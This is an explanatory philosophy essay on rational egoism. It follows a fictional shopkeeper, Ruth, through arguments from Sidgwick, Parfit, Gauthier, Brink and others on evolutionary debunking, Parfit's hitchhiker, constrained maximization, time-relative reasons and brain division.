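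The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with an imaginary Moral Answers Machine. If consulting it were the only way to be sure of acting rightly, you ought to consult it. This suggests that getting the right answer matters more than reaching it unaided. If so, moralists can't ignore disagreement either. Shaver responds more simply that there isn't much disagreement to worry about, because egoists are rare. Hills regards the agreement among everyone else as superficial, because utilitarians and Kantians have different theories of why we should help. But both think that the child's death would be bad and that this is part of the reason to prevent it.

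### Does evolution explain egoism away?

De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, try to resolve Sidgwick's dualism in favour of impartiality by asking where our beliefs come from. In the form in which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it, the argument has four steps:

1. Believing in rational egoism helps people to reproduce, whether or not egoism is true.
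2. People would therefore find egoism convincing even if it were false, so the fact that they find it convincing is no evidence for it.
3. Some other beliefs about what we ought to do, such as utilitarianism, do not help people to reproduce.
4. So the fact that people find utilitarianism convincing can still count as evidence for it.

The argument is about evidence and can't show that egoism is false. Kahane draws an analogy with people who discover that they admire a cult leader only because somebody brainwashed them. They haven't learned that the leader is a fraud, but they no longer have any reason to believe the leader is genuine.

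The first step is doubtful. In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, Crisp (2025) points out that natural selection should favour people who care about their relatives as well as themselves. Kahane adds that evolutionary theorists have long considered outright selfishness a poor strategy in the small, close communities where our ancestors lived. If anything, evolution may explain why most people reject egoism.

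De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that egoism's advice is at least much closer than utilitarianism's to that of kin altruism. But egoism and kin altruism can give opposite advice. Kin altruism might require a mother to die for her children whether or not she cares about them, while egoism would require it only if a longer life would be worse for her. It is also hard to see why doubts about kin altruism should extend to egoism, since nobody has a plausible argument that derives egoism from kin altruism. Even if a bias towards oneself was useful, Crisp notes that arithmetic was useful too, and that is no reason to doubt that 7 + 5 = 12.

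A second problem affects impartial concern. Utilitarianism tells people to give everyone's good equal weight, which they can't do without some belief about what is good or bad for people, such as that pain is bad. Few beliefs are easier to explain by evolution. As the philosopher Sharon Street observed, a creature that enjoyed having its bones broken would have left few descendants. Kahane concludes that de Lazari-Radek and Singer face a dilemma. If an evolutionary origin discredits a belief, it discredits the belief that pain is bad, and leaves us without the beliefs about people's good that impartial concern needs. If careful reflection can rescue the belief about pain, it might also rescue the belief that we may favour ourselves.

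De Lazari-Radek and Singer answer that nobody needs to believe that pain is bad in order to avoid it, so the belief gave no evolutionary advantage. But the same seems true of believing in egoism, since Ruth would have reached for the painkiller without any theory of rationality.

The evolutionary argument also fits badly with the complaint about blue eyes. Anyone who makes that complaint assumes Ruth has a reason to relieve her own pain and asks why her concern should stop there. If evolution discredits her reason to care about herself, she has no reason left to extend to the man. De Lazari-Radek and Singer can avoid this problem by treating impartial concern as self-evident, but then they can't also use the complaint about arbitrariness to argue for it.

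Even a successful debunking argument would undermine only Ruth's beliefs about reasons, and wouldn't give her a motive to stop wanting the painkiller. Kahane notes that such arguments lose their force for anyone who thinks values depend on our attitudes, and that strict impartiality is very hard to defend on that view. Ruth might find that view appealing.

### Where Crisp comes down

In 2016, Crisp held in *Rossian Pluralism, Egoism, and Pleasure* that Sidgwick's dualism survived the evolutionary argument and that egoism was no more open to debunking than impartial benevolence. By 2025 he was less sure of egoism. He now compares two choices. In the first, two acts would cause the same injustice, and the only difference is that one would produce more happiness. Crisp thinks no reasonable person could deny that there is a reason to choose the happier outcome. In the second, which is Ruth's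 choice in the waiting room, either he does better and an innocent person does worse, or the reverse, with everything else equal. Here he is more inclined to accept a debunking explanation of the pull towards favouring himself.

He explains the difference by saying that the first choice depends on value and the second on identity, which he considers a less secure basis for a rational judgment. He imagines one planet whose inhabitants throw away value for no reason, and another whose inhabitants sacrifice their own good for others and attach no importance to who they are. He finds the first group's rationality easier to doubt. That seems right, but it shows only that a rational person *could* be unselfish. It doesn't settle whether people on a third planet, where everyone behaves like Ruth, would be irrational or merely unpleasant.

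Crisp recommends suspending judgment about egoism rather than concluding that it is false, because philosophers who are equally well placed to judge still disagree. People's own views may still seem true to them, but he thinks they should stop assuming that they are right and their opponents are wrong. On that advice, it may still seem to Ruth that only her toothache matters, but she shouldn't be confident that this is true.

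## A stranded traveller: when being selfish is bad for the selfish person

Ruth's car breaks down at midnight in a desert. She stops the only other driver on the road, a stranger. She has no money with her, so she promises him a large reward if he takes her home. But Ruth can't lie convincingly, because she blushes or her voice gives her away. She also knows that she won't pay once she is home, since paying would then bring her nothing. The driver can tell, so he leaves her there for the night.

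*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) used this case to show that selfishness can be bad for the selfish person. Ruth would much rather pay the reward than spend the night in the desert. If she had been someone who keeps promises even at a loss, the driver would have believed her and taken her home.

Parfit argues that Ruth can't decide at the roadside to pay, even though deciding would get her home, because nobody can decide to do something they know they won't do. Ruth knows that by the time she reaches her front door she will already have had her lift, so paying will be worse for her, and she never does what she believes will be worse for her. If she could decide to pay, she would not be that kind of person.

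Ruth could make the best choice open to her at every moment and still be stranded, because the harm comes from her disposition. Parfit sets aside cases where the harm comes from bad judgment, such as a thief who steals whenever he expects to get away with it, but who may often be wrong and end up in prison. People whom Parfit calls "never self-denying" would be stranded too, even if they were much warmer than Ruth. They never do what they believe will be worse for them, though they may love their families and often act out of love.

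Parfit calls a theory *indirectly individually self-defeating* when someone who tries to achieve the aims it gives them will, on the whole, achieve them less well. He thought this was probably true of rational egoism, which he called the Self-interest Theory, for most people during most of their lives.

In a later version, the Alignment Forum's online article *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, the traveller is about to die of thirst and the driver is an expert at reading faces. Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, an online explanation of the same problem, points out that being willing to pay can benefit the traveller even if the driver sometimes misjudges people. Suppose the price is $1,000, Ruth values her life at $1,000,000, and the driver rescues 60% of travellers who would pay and 50% of those who wouldn't. Being willing to pay is then worth 0.6 × $999,000 = $599,400 to her, and being unwilling is worth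 $500,000. A causal reasoner who reaches the city will still refuse to pay, because nothing she does there can put her back in the desert. A driver who reads faces perfectly would foresee this and not rescue her.

An updateless Ruth would pay, because paying is part of the policy that looked best before the driver stopped. She could do this without feeling any gratitude. Ruth is stranded because she combines selfish values with a way of deciding that considers only what her act will now bring about. She could change how she decides and remain just as selfish. She could also get the ride without changing how she decides if she had a watch to hand over as security.

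### Butler's objection and the overworked writer

People suspected long before Parfit that selfishness was a poor way to become happy. Joseph Butler objected that a person has to want things other than happiness before happiness can consist in getting them. Ruth could reply that she wants those things for herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a harder example for her, in which someone benefits from helping others. This person, it seems, must want others to do well for its own sake, or helping them would bring no satisfaction. An egoist can answer that the helper may enjoy being the one who helps because it satisfies a desire for power. Butler's objection therefore shows that Ruth must want things other than happiness, but not that she must want anything for someone else's sake.

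Butler was discussing what happiness consists of, whereas John Stuart Mill claimed that to become happy, people must fix their minds on something other than their own happiness. Parfit illustrates this with a writer called Kate, whose strongest desire is to write the best books she can. That passion makes her work rewarding, and if she cared much less, her work would bore her. But she often works until she collapses with exhaustion and becomes depressed for a time. If she worked a little less, her books would be slightly worse, but she would be happier.

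Kate is a hedonist about welfare and a rational egoist, so she believes she acts irrationally whenever she overworks. She could stop on any given evening. But to make sure she always stopped, she would have to weaken her desire to write well, and that would reduce her happiness more than the collapses do. Parfit calls her behaviour "rational irrationality", because it would be irrational for her to get rid of the motives that lead her to act irrationally.

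The example depends on hedonism. If Kate's welfare consisted in getting what she wants, overworking might be good for her, since it makes her books better. Parfit added the desert case for readers who reject hedonism.

Even so, Kate's case threatens selfish values more than the desert case does. Ruth can escape the desert by changing how she decides, but to get Kate's kind of happiness she would have to want something else for its own sake, and want it more than her own welfare. Parfit notes that people can change their motives by forming habits, changing jobs, reading certain books or having children. If Ruth could acquire a passion like Kate's in one of these ways, and it would make her happier, she would have a selfish reason to stop being purely selfish. The general argument that agents want to keep their present values does not apply here, because it excludes cases where those values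 favour the change.

### Does wanting happiness make people less happy?

Mauss, Tamir and colleagues suggested in *Can Seeking Happiness Make People Happy?* (2011) how aiming at happiness might backfire. A student who badly wants good grades can be disappointed with her progress and still get them. But when someone badly wants to be happy, disappointment with how happy they are makes them less happy. This should happen mostly when life is going well, because people in trouble can blame their circumstances for their unhappiness.

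They first surveyed 59 women in the Denver area, who rated their agreement with seven statements about happiness. One statement comes close to hedonistic egoism, saying that the respondent values things in life "only to the extent that they influence my personal happiness". Among women who had been under little stress, those who valued happiness more had lower well-being. On average, a woman who valued happiness one standard deviation more scored 0.60 to 0.76 standard deviations lower on three measures of well-being and 0.59 higher on symptoms of depression. Among highly stressed women, there was almost no relationship.

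Unhappy people might simply value happiness more, so Mauss and colleagues also ran an experiment, with 69 women in the final analysis. Some read a fake newspaper article about the benefits of being happy, and the others read the same article with "making accurate judgments" in place of happiness. Each then watched a two-minute film clip, either a happy one in which a figure skater won a gold medal or a sad one in which a man lost his wife. Among those who watched the happy clip, the women who had read about happiness reported a lower ratio of positive to negative feelings than the control group, and which article they had read accounted for about 15% of the variation. They also rated their disappointment with their feelings at 3.1 on a nine-point scale, compared with 1.7 in the control group. The article had no detectable effect on women who watched the sad clip.

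Both studies were small, and their participants were all women living in the United States. Later results are mixed. Hansenne (2021), in *Valuing Happiness is Not a Good Way of Pursuing Happiness*, surveyed 683 people and only partly confirmed that valuing happiness goes with lower well-being. *Psychological inflexibility and valuing happiness*, a study of Spanish women, found that valuing happiness was linked to only one of three measures of well-being, negative feelings. Hansenne also found that people who reported organizing their daily lives more around things that made them happy were happier, more satisfied with life and less depressed. A sensible hedonistic egoist would presumably plan her days this way, so this result counts against the idea that aiming at happiness prevents it.

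*Unpacking the Pursuit of Happiness* (Zerwas, Ford and colleagues, 2024) may explain why the results differ. Using five samples with 1,815 people, the researchers showed that the original questionnaire mixed two attitudes. People who aspire to happiness treat it as a very important goal, while people who are concerned about happiness keep judging whether they are happy enough. In the three samples where the researchers compared these attitudes with well-being, concern correlated at −0.44 with a combined measure of well-being, and aspiration at only −0.05. One group also kept diaries for eight days. The more concerned people were about happiness, the worse they felt about their feelings during the best event of the day, and this partly accounted for their lower well-being six months later.

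The statement that sounds like hedonistic egoism measures aspiration, the harmless attitude. These findings are correlational, so they don't show that worrying about happiness causes unhappiness. But if it does, Ruth should stop checking how happy she is, and she can do that without wanting happiness any less.

She may have more reason to worry about loneliness. Mauss, Savino and colleagues suggest in *The pursuit of happiness can be lonely* that striving for happiness can damage people's ties with others when they think of happiness as a personal gain. Zerwas and colleagues mention earlier research in Russia and East Asia, where people who valued happiness more had higher well-being, apparently because they defined happiness more socially. Ruth looks in on her neighbour only because he takes in her parcels, so she may be missing some of this benefit. But all these researchers measured how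 much people valued happiness, not whether they cared about other people for those people's own sake, so the studies don't show how many people would be better off with a strong unselfish desire.

### The constrained maximizer

The prisoner's dilemma seems to offer a quicker argument that egoism defeats itself, since two egoists who both defect do worse than two people who both cooperate. Gauthier thinks this is too quick. Suppose each of ten people can pay $5 to provide a benefit worth $1 to all ten, including the payer. If everyone pays, each gains $5 overall. But each person is $4 better off not paying, whatever the others do. An egoist who keeps her $5 can fairly say that she did the best she could, and that if she is worse off than she might have been, it is because the other nine didn't pay.

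Gauthier's own argument is about an individual egoist whom other people can recognize as one. He compares her with a *constrained maximizer*, who cooperates with people she expects to cooperate and defects against everyone else. When two constrained maximizers meet and recognize each other, both cooperate. An egoist whom a constrained maximizer recognizes as an egoist gets only the payoff for mutual defection. The argument doesn't depend on reputation, because it applies even to people who will face only one such dilemma in their lives. It also doesn't depend on the two players simply reasoning alike, since each responds to what she expects the other to do.

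Constrained maximizers sometimes make mistakes, and whether their disposition benefits them depends on how often they make them. Suppose that exploiting someone is worth 1, mutual cooperation 2/3, mutual defection 1/3, and being exploited 0. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximizers in the population, and let everyone else be an egoist who always defects. When two constrained maximizers meet, they recognize each other and cooperate with probability *p*, and otherwise both defect. When a constrained maximizer meets an egoist, the egoist exploits her with probability *q*, and otherwise both defect.

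A constrained maximizer always starts from 1/3, the value of mutual defection. With probability *rp* she meets someone like herself and they cooperate, which gains her another 1/3. With probability (1 − *r*)*q* an egoist exploits her, which costs her 1/3. Her expected payoff is therefore:

1/3 + *rp*/3 − (1 − *r*)*q*/3

An egoist also starts from 1/3 and gains another 2/3 with probability *rq*, when she meets a constrained maximizer and exploits her:

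1/3 + 2*rq*/3

The constrained maximizer does better if *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* is greater than 2*rq*. Moving the terms in *q* to one side gives *rp* > (1 + *r*)*q*, so the condition is:

*p*/*q* > (*r* + 1)/*r*

If half the population are constrained maximizers, *p* must be more than three times *q* for them to do better than egoists. For example, if *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.2, a constrained maximizer's expected payoff is 0.45 and an egoist's is 0.40. If *q* rises to 0.4, the constrained maximizer's payoff falls to about 0.42 and the egoist's rises to about 0.47.

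The condition is much harder to meet when constrained maximizers are rare. If one person in ten is a constrained maximizer, *p* must be more than 11 times *q*, and if one in a hundred is, more than 101 times. Even if almost everyone is, *p* must be about twice *q*. So Ruth can't tell whether she would gain by changing unless she knows how many of her neighbours are constrained maximizers and how well they judge character. Gauthier accepts that this is an empirical question, but he expects cooperators to get better at recognizing one another because they have so much to gain from it.

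Ruth might do better still by pretending to be trustworthy. Parfit points out that she could then make agreements and break them when nobody will find out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this feasible, since people who see Ruth treat others well for long enough will think she cares about others, and many won't mind what her real motives are. Pretending would also spare her the sacrifices that a sincere convert might have to make. Gauthier replies that pretending doesn't always work, because others may see through it or the strain may be too great. It would fail in the desert, where Ruth can't control her face, but it is less likely to fail in her shop, where customers can check their change and have no way to check her motives.

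### Does a good disposition make the act rational?

Suppose Ruth has become trustworthy for selfish reasons, and the driver has taken her home. Is it now rational for her to pay him? Gauthier thinks people who want to maximize their own good can rationally stick to limits on how they pursue it. He describes the choice to become a cooperator as "the egoist's last act as an egoist". Parfit agrees that Ruth had good reason to become trustworthy, but denies that this makes paying rational.

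Parfit first describes a man whose house is being robbed. The robber threatens to shoot the man's children one by one unless he opens the safe, and will probably kill them all anyway so that nobody can identify the getaway car. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. He begs the robber to go on hurting him, so threats no longer work and the robber has little reason to stay. It was rational for the man to take the drug, even though it makes him act irrationally.

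Someone might object that the man is out of his mind, whereas Ruth pays calmly because she believes she should. Parfit has another case that addresses this objection. Two people live on an island, and neither can deceive the other. One has a bomb and has made himself someone who always carries out his threats, which he uses to enslave the other. The slave then makes himself believe that it is always rational to ignore threats, and he lets his master see the change. This is a good gamble, because the master now has nothing to gain by threatening him. But one day the master forgets and threatens to blow them both up unless the slave hands over a coconut. The slave knows the threat is real but refuses because of his new belief, and they both die. It was rational for him to acquire the belief, but Parfit thinks it was plainly irrational to act on it.

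A defender of Gauthier could say that keeping a promise is different, because Ruth's payment is part of an exchange that leaves her better off overall, while the slave's refusal benefits nobody. But the slave's disposition was also a good bet when he adopted it, so this reply needs a further principle about when a good policy justifies an act that leaves the person worse off. Roh (2005), in *Is the Disposition of Constrained Maximization Chosen Rationally?*, argues that Gauthier's arguments fail as long as he treats rationality as maximizing. An updateless reasoner has such a principle, since she judges each act by the policy it belongs to. She would pay the driver, but she has given up the assumption that a rational person always chooses the act that is best for her from that point on.

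Parfit also has an argument that doesn't rely on examples. Suppose egoism implies that Ruth should make herself believe it is rational to keep promises even when doing so is worse for her. If egoism is true, that belief is false, because egoism also implies that keeping such promises is irrational. If egoism is false, its implications are no evidence for anything. Either way, the fact that egoism implies Ruth should have this belief is no evidence that the belief is true.

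### A theory that recommends disbelief in itself

Parfit imagines a world where cheap, accurate lie detectors make it impossible for people to deceive one another. Nobody would then make agreements with a known egoist, and people might be unable to become trustworthy while still believing in egoism. Egoism could then imply that everyone should pay a hypnotist to make them believe some other theory and forget the visit. Parfit calls a theory *self-effacing* if it implies that everyone should stop believing it.

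Parfit doesn't think this would show that egoism is false. A man with a fatal illness might be happier if a hypnotist convinced him that he was healthy, but he would be just as ill. In the same way, believing in egoism could be bad for people even if egoism were true. Parfit sees no reason to assume that the best theory of rationality is also the best one to believe, though it would be simpler if it were.

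Egoism wouldn't fail by its own standards either. It gives each person the aim that their life go as well as possible, and being a consistent egoist serves that aim only if it makes their life better. Parfit compares egoism to a doctor who tells a patient to move to a healthier climate. If the patient stays and dies, the advice was not at fault. Likewise, if Ruth would be better off trustworthy and could change, egoism implies that she should change, so a loss she suffers because she refused is no objection to egoism.

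Unselfish theories have the same difficulty. Parfit thought that if everyone always tried to produce the best outcome for the world, the outcome might be worse, because people get much of their happiness from loving particular people and doing work they care about. Adams (1989) notes in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal?* that Parfit found egoism, consequentialism and common-sense morality all self-defeating in some way, but thought that only common-sense morality failed by its own standards.

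So the desert case bears on whether Ruth's outlook is stable, but it doesn't reveal a contradiction in her beliefs. If strangers could read her perfectly and she had nothing to leave as security, she would want to change how she decides, and perhaps what she believes about rationality. But she would have a selfish reason to change what she ultimately cares about only if, like Kate, she would be happier caring more about something else.

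## Saving for old age and dividing in two: which future people should a selfish person care about?

Ruth's nephew Leo is 25 and works in her shop. He is as selfish as she is, but he cares only about the next few years of his life. He knows he will probably live to be old, and will be poor at 70 if he never saves. He has thought this over calmly and it doesn't bother him. Ruth tells him to pay into a pension, because the money would do him far more good at 70 than it does now.

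Rational egoism supports Ruth's advice, since it requires each person to make their whole life go as well as possible, including the parts they don't care about. But Leo can reply that Ruth never gives money to Sam, even when it would do him more good than it does her, and that she thinks not caring about Sam is reason enough. Leo doesn't care about the old man he will become, so he can ask why that isn't reason enough for him.

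Henry Sidgwick thought that if an egoist may ask why she should give up her own happiness for someone else's, it must be fair to ask her why she should give up a pleasure today for a greater one later. He thought this question was unanswerable only for those who agreed with David Hume that the lasting self is a fiction, and he disagreed with Hume.

### Who benefits, and when

As Parfit (1982), in *Personal Identity and Rationality*, pointed out, the same theory goes by two names. Moralists who attack it call it egoism, and followers of Hume who attack it call it prudence. In his later book, Parfit combined the two attacks into an argument that doesn't depend on Hume's view of the self. Applied to Leo, it goes like this:

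1. Egoism implies that a reason can belong to one person only. The fact that a pension would be good for Leo gives Leo a reason to pay into it, but gives Ruth none.
2. Egoism also implies that a reason can't belong to one time only. If Leo will have a reason at 70 to want the money, he already has that reason at 25.
3. "Now" picks out a time in the same way that "I" picks out a person, and anyone deciding how to act is asking "What shall I do now?" So an egoist who lets Leo favour himself needs some ground for forbidding him to favour the present.
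4. The egoist might say that the present is only one time among many. But Leo is only one person among many, so the same argument would require him to give everyone's welfare equal weight.
5. The egoist might say instead that Leo may favour himself because he has to act from his own point of view. But the point of view he has to act from is his present one, so the same argument would let him go by what he cares about now.

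Whichever answer the egoist gives, it seems to support a rival theory. Parfit calls egoism "incompletely relative", because it ties reasons to persons and not to times:

| | Can a reason belong to one person only? | Can it belong to one time only? |
|---|---|---|
| **Impartial benevolence** | No | No |
| **Rational egoism** | Yes | No |
| **Present-aim theory** | Yes | Yes |

The simplest version of the *present-aim theory* applies the instrumental theory of rationality only to the desires a person has when they act. Parfit preferred a critical version, on which some desires are irrational and others may be rationally required.

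The present-aim theory does not imply that people should live for the moment. Parfit imagines being in agony that will end for good in a minute. Pressing a button would stop it at once, but it would return a few minutes later and last for fifty years. Someone who had reason to care only about their present state of mind ought to press the button, which is absurd. A present-aim theorist can advise against pressing it, because almost everyone in that position wants very much to avoid fifty years of agony.

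The critical version could even require Leo to care equally about every part of his life, and therefore to save for old age. It would still differ from egoism, because it would not require him to care most about his own welfare. Parfit gives the example of a man who chooses a painful death to save several other people. If he had let them die, he would have felt no remorse and the rest of his life would have been well worth living, so egoism implies that his choice is irrational. Parfit thinks the wish to save those people is at least as rational as the wish to look after oneself.

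None of this gives Ruth a reason to change what she wants. She wants her whole life to go well, so on the simplest present-aim theory she should save for her old age and ignore Sam, as she already does. But this does take away her grounds for calling Leo irrational. It also weakens one defence of her preference for herself, that she feels her own pains and not other people's. She feels the toothache she has today, but she doesn't feel the one she will have at 70 any more than she feels Sam's.

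### Does Leo get his money back?

Brink (2010), in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*, argues that one principle explains why an egoist should care who benefits but not when. The principle is that it makes sense to give something up if you are the one who is compensated. If Leo pays into the pension, he goes without now and benefits later, so he is compensated automatically. If Ruth gives Sam the seat at the hockey game, he has the fun and she gets nothing unless he does something for her in return. Brink adds that an egoist can still give less weight to a distant benefit because it is uncertain, so Leo may take into account the chance that he will die before he is 70.

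Leo could object that the 25-year-old goes without and the 70-year-old gets the money. Brink has several answers. If we keep separate accounts for different parts of a life, it is hard to see why we should stop at decades rather than single moments, and a moment is too short to be compensated for anything. Longer stretches can be compensated, but they overlap. The day on which Leo makes a payment belongs to his twenties, to the first half of his life and to the stretch from 25 to 70, and nothing determines which of these has to be repaid. Many of the things people want, such as finishing a big project, also take longer than a short stretch of life.

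Brink compares Leo to a nation to explain how the whole of him can make the decision when most of his life hasn't happened yet. A few people can take a nation to war on behalf of all its citizens, and Leo at 25 can similarly act on behalf of Leo at every age.

These are good reasons for keeping one account per person. But they work best against someone who thinks that the Leo of this moment is a separate being with interests of his own. The present-aim theory doesn't need such a being, because it concerns the desires that Leo, the whole person, has now. Leo can agree that he will get his money back at 70 and still ask why he should pay for something he doesn't want. To answer him, Brink seems to need the egoist's assumption, which Leo doesn't share, that people have reason to pursue their own good whether or not they care about it.

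Perhaps the egoist doesn't need a principle to justify treating persons differently from times. *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?* (Adams 1989) draws a comparison with sensations. Parfit thinks it rationally important whether a sensation is painful, but presumably not whether it is the smell of eucalyptus. He thinks this difference is obvious and gives no argument for it. People who find egoism plausible can say the same about the difference between persons and times. Temkin (2016), in *On the Nature and Structure of Self‐Interest, Morality and Practical Reasoning*, also doubts that there is any general requirement to treat people, places and times alike, and thinks there are compelling reasons to treat persons differently from times.

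The comparison between "I" and "now" therefore doesn't refute egoism. But Adams is not an egoist himself. He is convinced by Parfit's simpler point that some other aims are as rational as looking after oneself. His reply shows that people who already find egoism plausible may go on believing it, but it gives Leo no reason to start a pension.

Parfit noticed that "here" works like "I" and "now". He thought a theory of what to do can normally leave out "here" because nobody can be in two places at once. His best-known thought experiment describes someone who comes close to doing that.

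### One brain, two patients

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* describes the common assumption that I am justified in having special concern for a future person only if that person will be me. Egoists usually take this for granted. Parfit tested it with a story about identical triplets.

Imagine that Ruth is one of the triplets and all three are in a car crash. Ruth's body is beyond repair but her brain is unharmed, while her sisters have sound bodies and ruined brains. Surgeons divide Ruth's brain and put one half into each sister's body. Two women, Lefty and Righty, wake up. Each seems to remember growing up as Ruth, has Ruth's character and plans, and believes that she is Ruth.

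Some of this has already happened. Many people have survived a stroke or injury that disabled one half of the upper brain. Surgeons have also cut the connections between the two halves, which left some patients with what seem to be two separate streams of consciousness. Parfit also has to assume that either half of the brain could do everything the whole brain does, and that surgeons could divide the lower brain without damaging it, which will probably never be possible. He thinks this impossibility doesn't matter because it is only technical.

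Ruth can't be the same person as both Lefty and Righty, because then Lefty and Righty would be the same person as each other. But they can live on different continents and meet years later as strangers, and if one of them died, the other would still be alive.

Nothing favours saying that Ruth is one of the women rather than the other, since each has half of her brain and all of her memories. Someone who believes in souls could say that Ruth's soul went into one of them, but nobody could find out which, since both women would be equally sure that they had it. Parfit concludes that Ruth is best described as neither of them.

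The philosopher David Lewis proposed instead that two people had been sharing Ruth's body all along. *Parfit on Division*, a critical commentary on the argument, maintains that our current rules for deciding who is who don't settle the case, and recommends leaving it unsettled until somebody gives a good reason to change the rules.

Parfit need not mind much, because he thinks the question is empty. He compares it to asking what became of the French Socialist Party when it split in 1881. Someone who knows which members went where knows everything that happened, even if they can't say whether the old party survived. Similarly, on Parfit's view of people, which he calls *reductionism*, Ruth's survival consists in facts about her brain, body and mental life, and there is no further fact about whether the person who wakes up is really her.

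### Why Ruth would care about both

If the surgeons had accidentally destroyed the right half of Ruth's brain and transplanted only the left, she would have survived as Lefty, just as real patients survive with half a brain. Parfit asks of the case where both transplants work, "How could a double success be a failure?" Lefty has the same half of the brain and the same memories in both cases.

Suppose that, before the operation, Ruth learns that Lefty will wake up in terrible pain unless Ruth pays for a drug. If Ruth cares only about people who will be *her*, she should pay when she expects the surgeons to drop the other half, and keep her money when she expects them to succeed with both halves. But Lefty's pain will be the same in both cases, and so will everything that connects Lefty to Ruth. It is hard to believe that Ruth's reason to prevent the pain depends on what happens to the other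 half of her brain.

Parfit puts the point in a formula:

PI = R + U

PI is personal identity. R is psychological connectedness, psychological continuity or both, with the right kind of cause, and Parfit thinks any cause could count. U is uniqueness, which means that R holds between Ruth and only one future person. When both operations succeed, R still holds but U doesn't, so identity doesn't either. Parfit thinks that what matters most must be Ruth's relation to Lefty, and U adds nothing to that relation because it depends on whether somebody else is alive.

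*Psychological connectedness* consists of direct psychological links. Ruth at 40 has such a link with Ruth at 39 if she remembers something she did then, carries out an intention she formed then, or still has a belief, desire or character trait she had then. Connectedness comes in degrees. Parfit counts it as strong if there are at least half as many links from one day to the next as there are each day in the lives of nearly all actual people.

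*Psychological continuity* consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. Ruth at 70 may remember almost nothing about being 25. But she is strongly connected to herself the day before, and the same is true of each earlier day back to 25. She is therefore psychologically continuous with her 25-year-old self, though only weakly connected to her.

Parfit allows that losing U could make a small difference. It might be unpleasant to live in the same world as your double, and if Ruth had wanted above all to write a certain book, it would be pointless for both women to write it. Someone torn between becoming a novelist and a philosopher, though, might welcome the chance to do both. Regarding division as nearly as bad as death would be like refusing a drug that doubled your remaining years, except that in division the extra years run at the same time.

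If Parfit is right, Ruth has to decide what she means by "let me do well". If "me" means only someone identical to her, her selfish concern ends at the operation. If it means any future person psychologically connected to her, her concern extends to two people, who may later want the same house or the same husband.

### Ways of resisting the argument

The argument works only if there is no further fact about who Ruth is. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm held that "Will I be Lefty?" must have a definite answer, even if all our usual ways of answering it fail. If Chisholm is right and Ruth will be Righty, she can plausibly regard Lefty as a rival with a false claim to her life, and might even hope that Lefty dies soon. Parfit accepts that this attitude would be defensible if Chisholm's view were true, but he rejects the view because he thinks all the evidence is against it.

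Jacob Ross considers the same kind of case in *Personal identity and the irrelevance of self-interest* and draws a stronger conclusion, that nobody can rationally give special weight to their own self-interest. His argument uses fewer assumptions than Parfit's and is compatible with more theories of personal identity, so rejecting Parfit's theory may not be enough to avoid Ross's conclusion. Parfit's conclusion lets Ruth favour the people who are psychologically connected to her, but if Ross is right, she has no rational basis for favouring anyone on grounds of self-interest, even in ordinary life.

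Mark Johnston, another philosopher who has replied to Parfit, agrees that Ruth could reasonably extend her self-concern to both women. But he treats division as an exception. In ordinary life, Ruth's self-concern has only one candidate, and she can reasonably care about that person because that person will be her. A case in which identity isn't what matters doesn't show that it never is. This protects Ruth's everyday selfishness, but she has to admit that she could have a reason to care specially about someone who isn't her, and explain why that reason counts for so little when identity is present.

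The meaning of "what matters" is also somewhat unclear. *Parfit on Division* separates three questions: whose future it is reasonable to have selfish concern for, whose pains it is reasonable to anticipate, and what is valuable about survival. The answers might differ. For example, Ruth might have reason to buy painkillers for Lefty without having reason to expect to feel Lefty's pain.

Parfit's comparison shows that Ruth's relation to Lefty is about as good as ordinary survival, but not how good ordinary survival is, so someone could accept it and conclude that neither matters much. The philosopher Richard Swinburne claimed that physical and psychological continuity have no value in themselves. John Perry, who shares Parfit's reductionism, thought that a person's basic reason to prevent their own future pain was no stronger than their reason to prevent a stranger's, though they might have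 a further reason if the pain would interfere with their projects. Parfit calls the view that people have no reason for special concern about their own futures the Extreme Claim. He could find no argument that refuted it, and none that refuted the more moderate claim that psychological connection does justify special concern. The fact that nearly everyone has this concern doesn't settle the question, because evolution could explain it whether or not it is justified.

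### Caring less about later

On the moderate claim, Leo has a better answer to his aunt. He is closely connected to himself next month, but he will probably share few memories, plans or tastes with himself at 70. Parfit argues that connectedness is one of people's two reasons to care about their future, and that it can't be irrational to care less when one of those reasons is weaker. So Leo may care less about his old age because of this weaker connection, not because old age is far away in time. If he stayed exactly the same until he was 70, the argument wouldn't apply.

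An egoist might reply that every part of Leo's future is equally his. Parfit answers that the birds outside his window share an ancestor with him, so in one sense they are as much his relatives as his own children are. But nobody would think he should therefore leave the birds an equal share of his money. In the same way, the fact that Leo at 70 will still be Leo doesn't show how much Leo has to care now about himself at 70.

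Brink thinks this argument, if it worked, would prove more than Parfit claims. Concern should be proportional to whatever justifies it, so Leo would be required, not just allowed, to care less about his old age. Brink rejects both conclusions, and his comparison of a person with a nation suggests one reason. A minister who acts for the whole country shouldn't favour the region she comes from. Similarly, if Leo at 25 acts for the whole of Leo, he shouldn't favour the years closest to that age.

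How much the argument matters depends on how fast Leo's concern declines. Dufner's *Subjective Prudential Value* (2011) gives the example of a 20% discount on benefits and harms in the distant future. If Jones can have one unit of happiness now in exchange for 100 units of grief later, the grief still counts as 80 units, and she would be foolish to accept. With this discount, Leo should give up 1 unit of welfare now for anything over 1.25 units in his old age, which a decent pension could easily provide.

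A steeper discount changes the answer completely. Suppose Leo's concern halves every year. A benefit of size *B* that arrives in *t* years is then worth this much to him now:

*B* × (1/2)^*t*

| Years until the benefit | Weight he gives it now | Benefit that would just repay a cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 32 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 1,024 |
| 45 | about 1 in 35 trillion | about 35 trillion |

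Leo would refuse to pay 1 now for a benefit of 500 in ten years, because that benefit is worth only about 0.49 to him today. He would turn down any realistic pension for the same reason.

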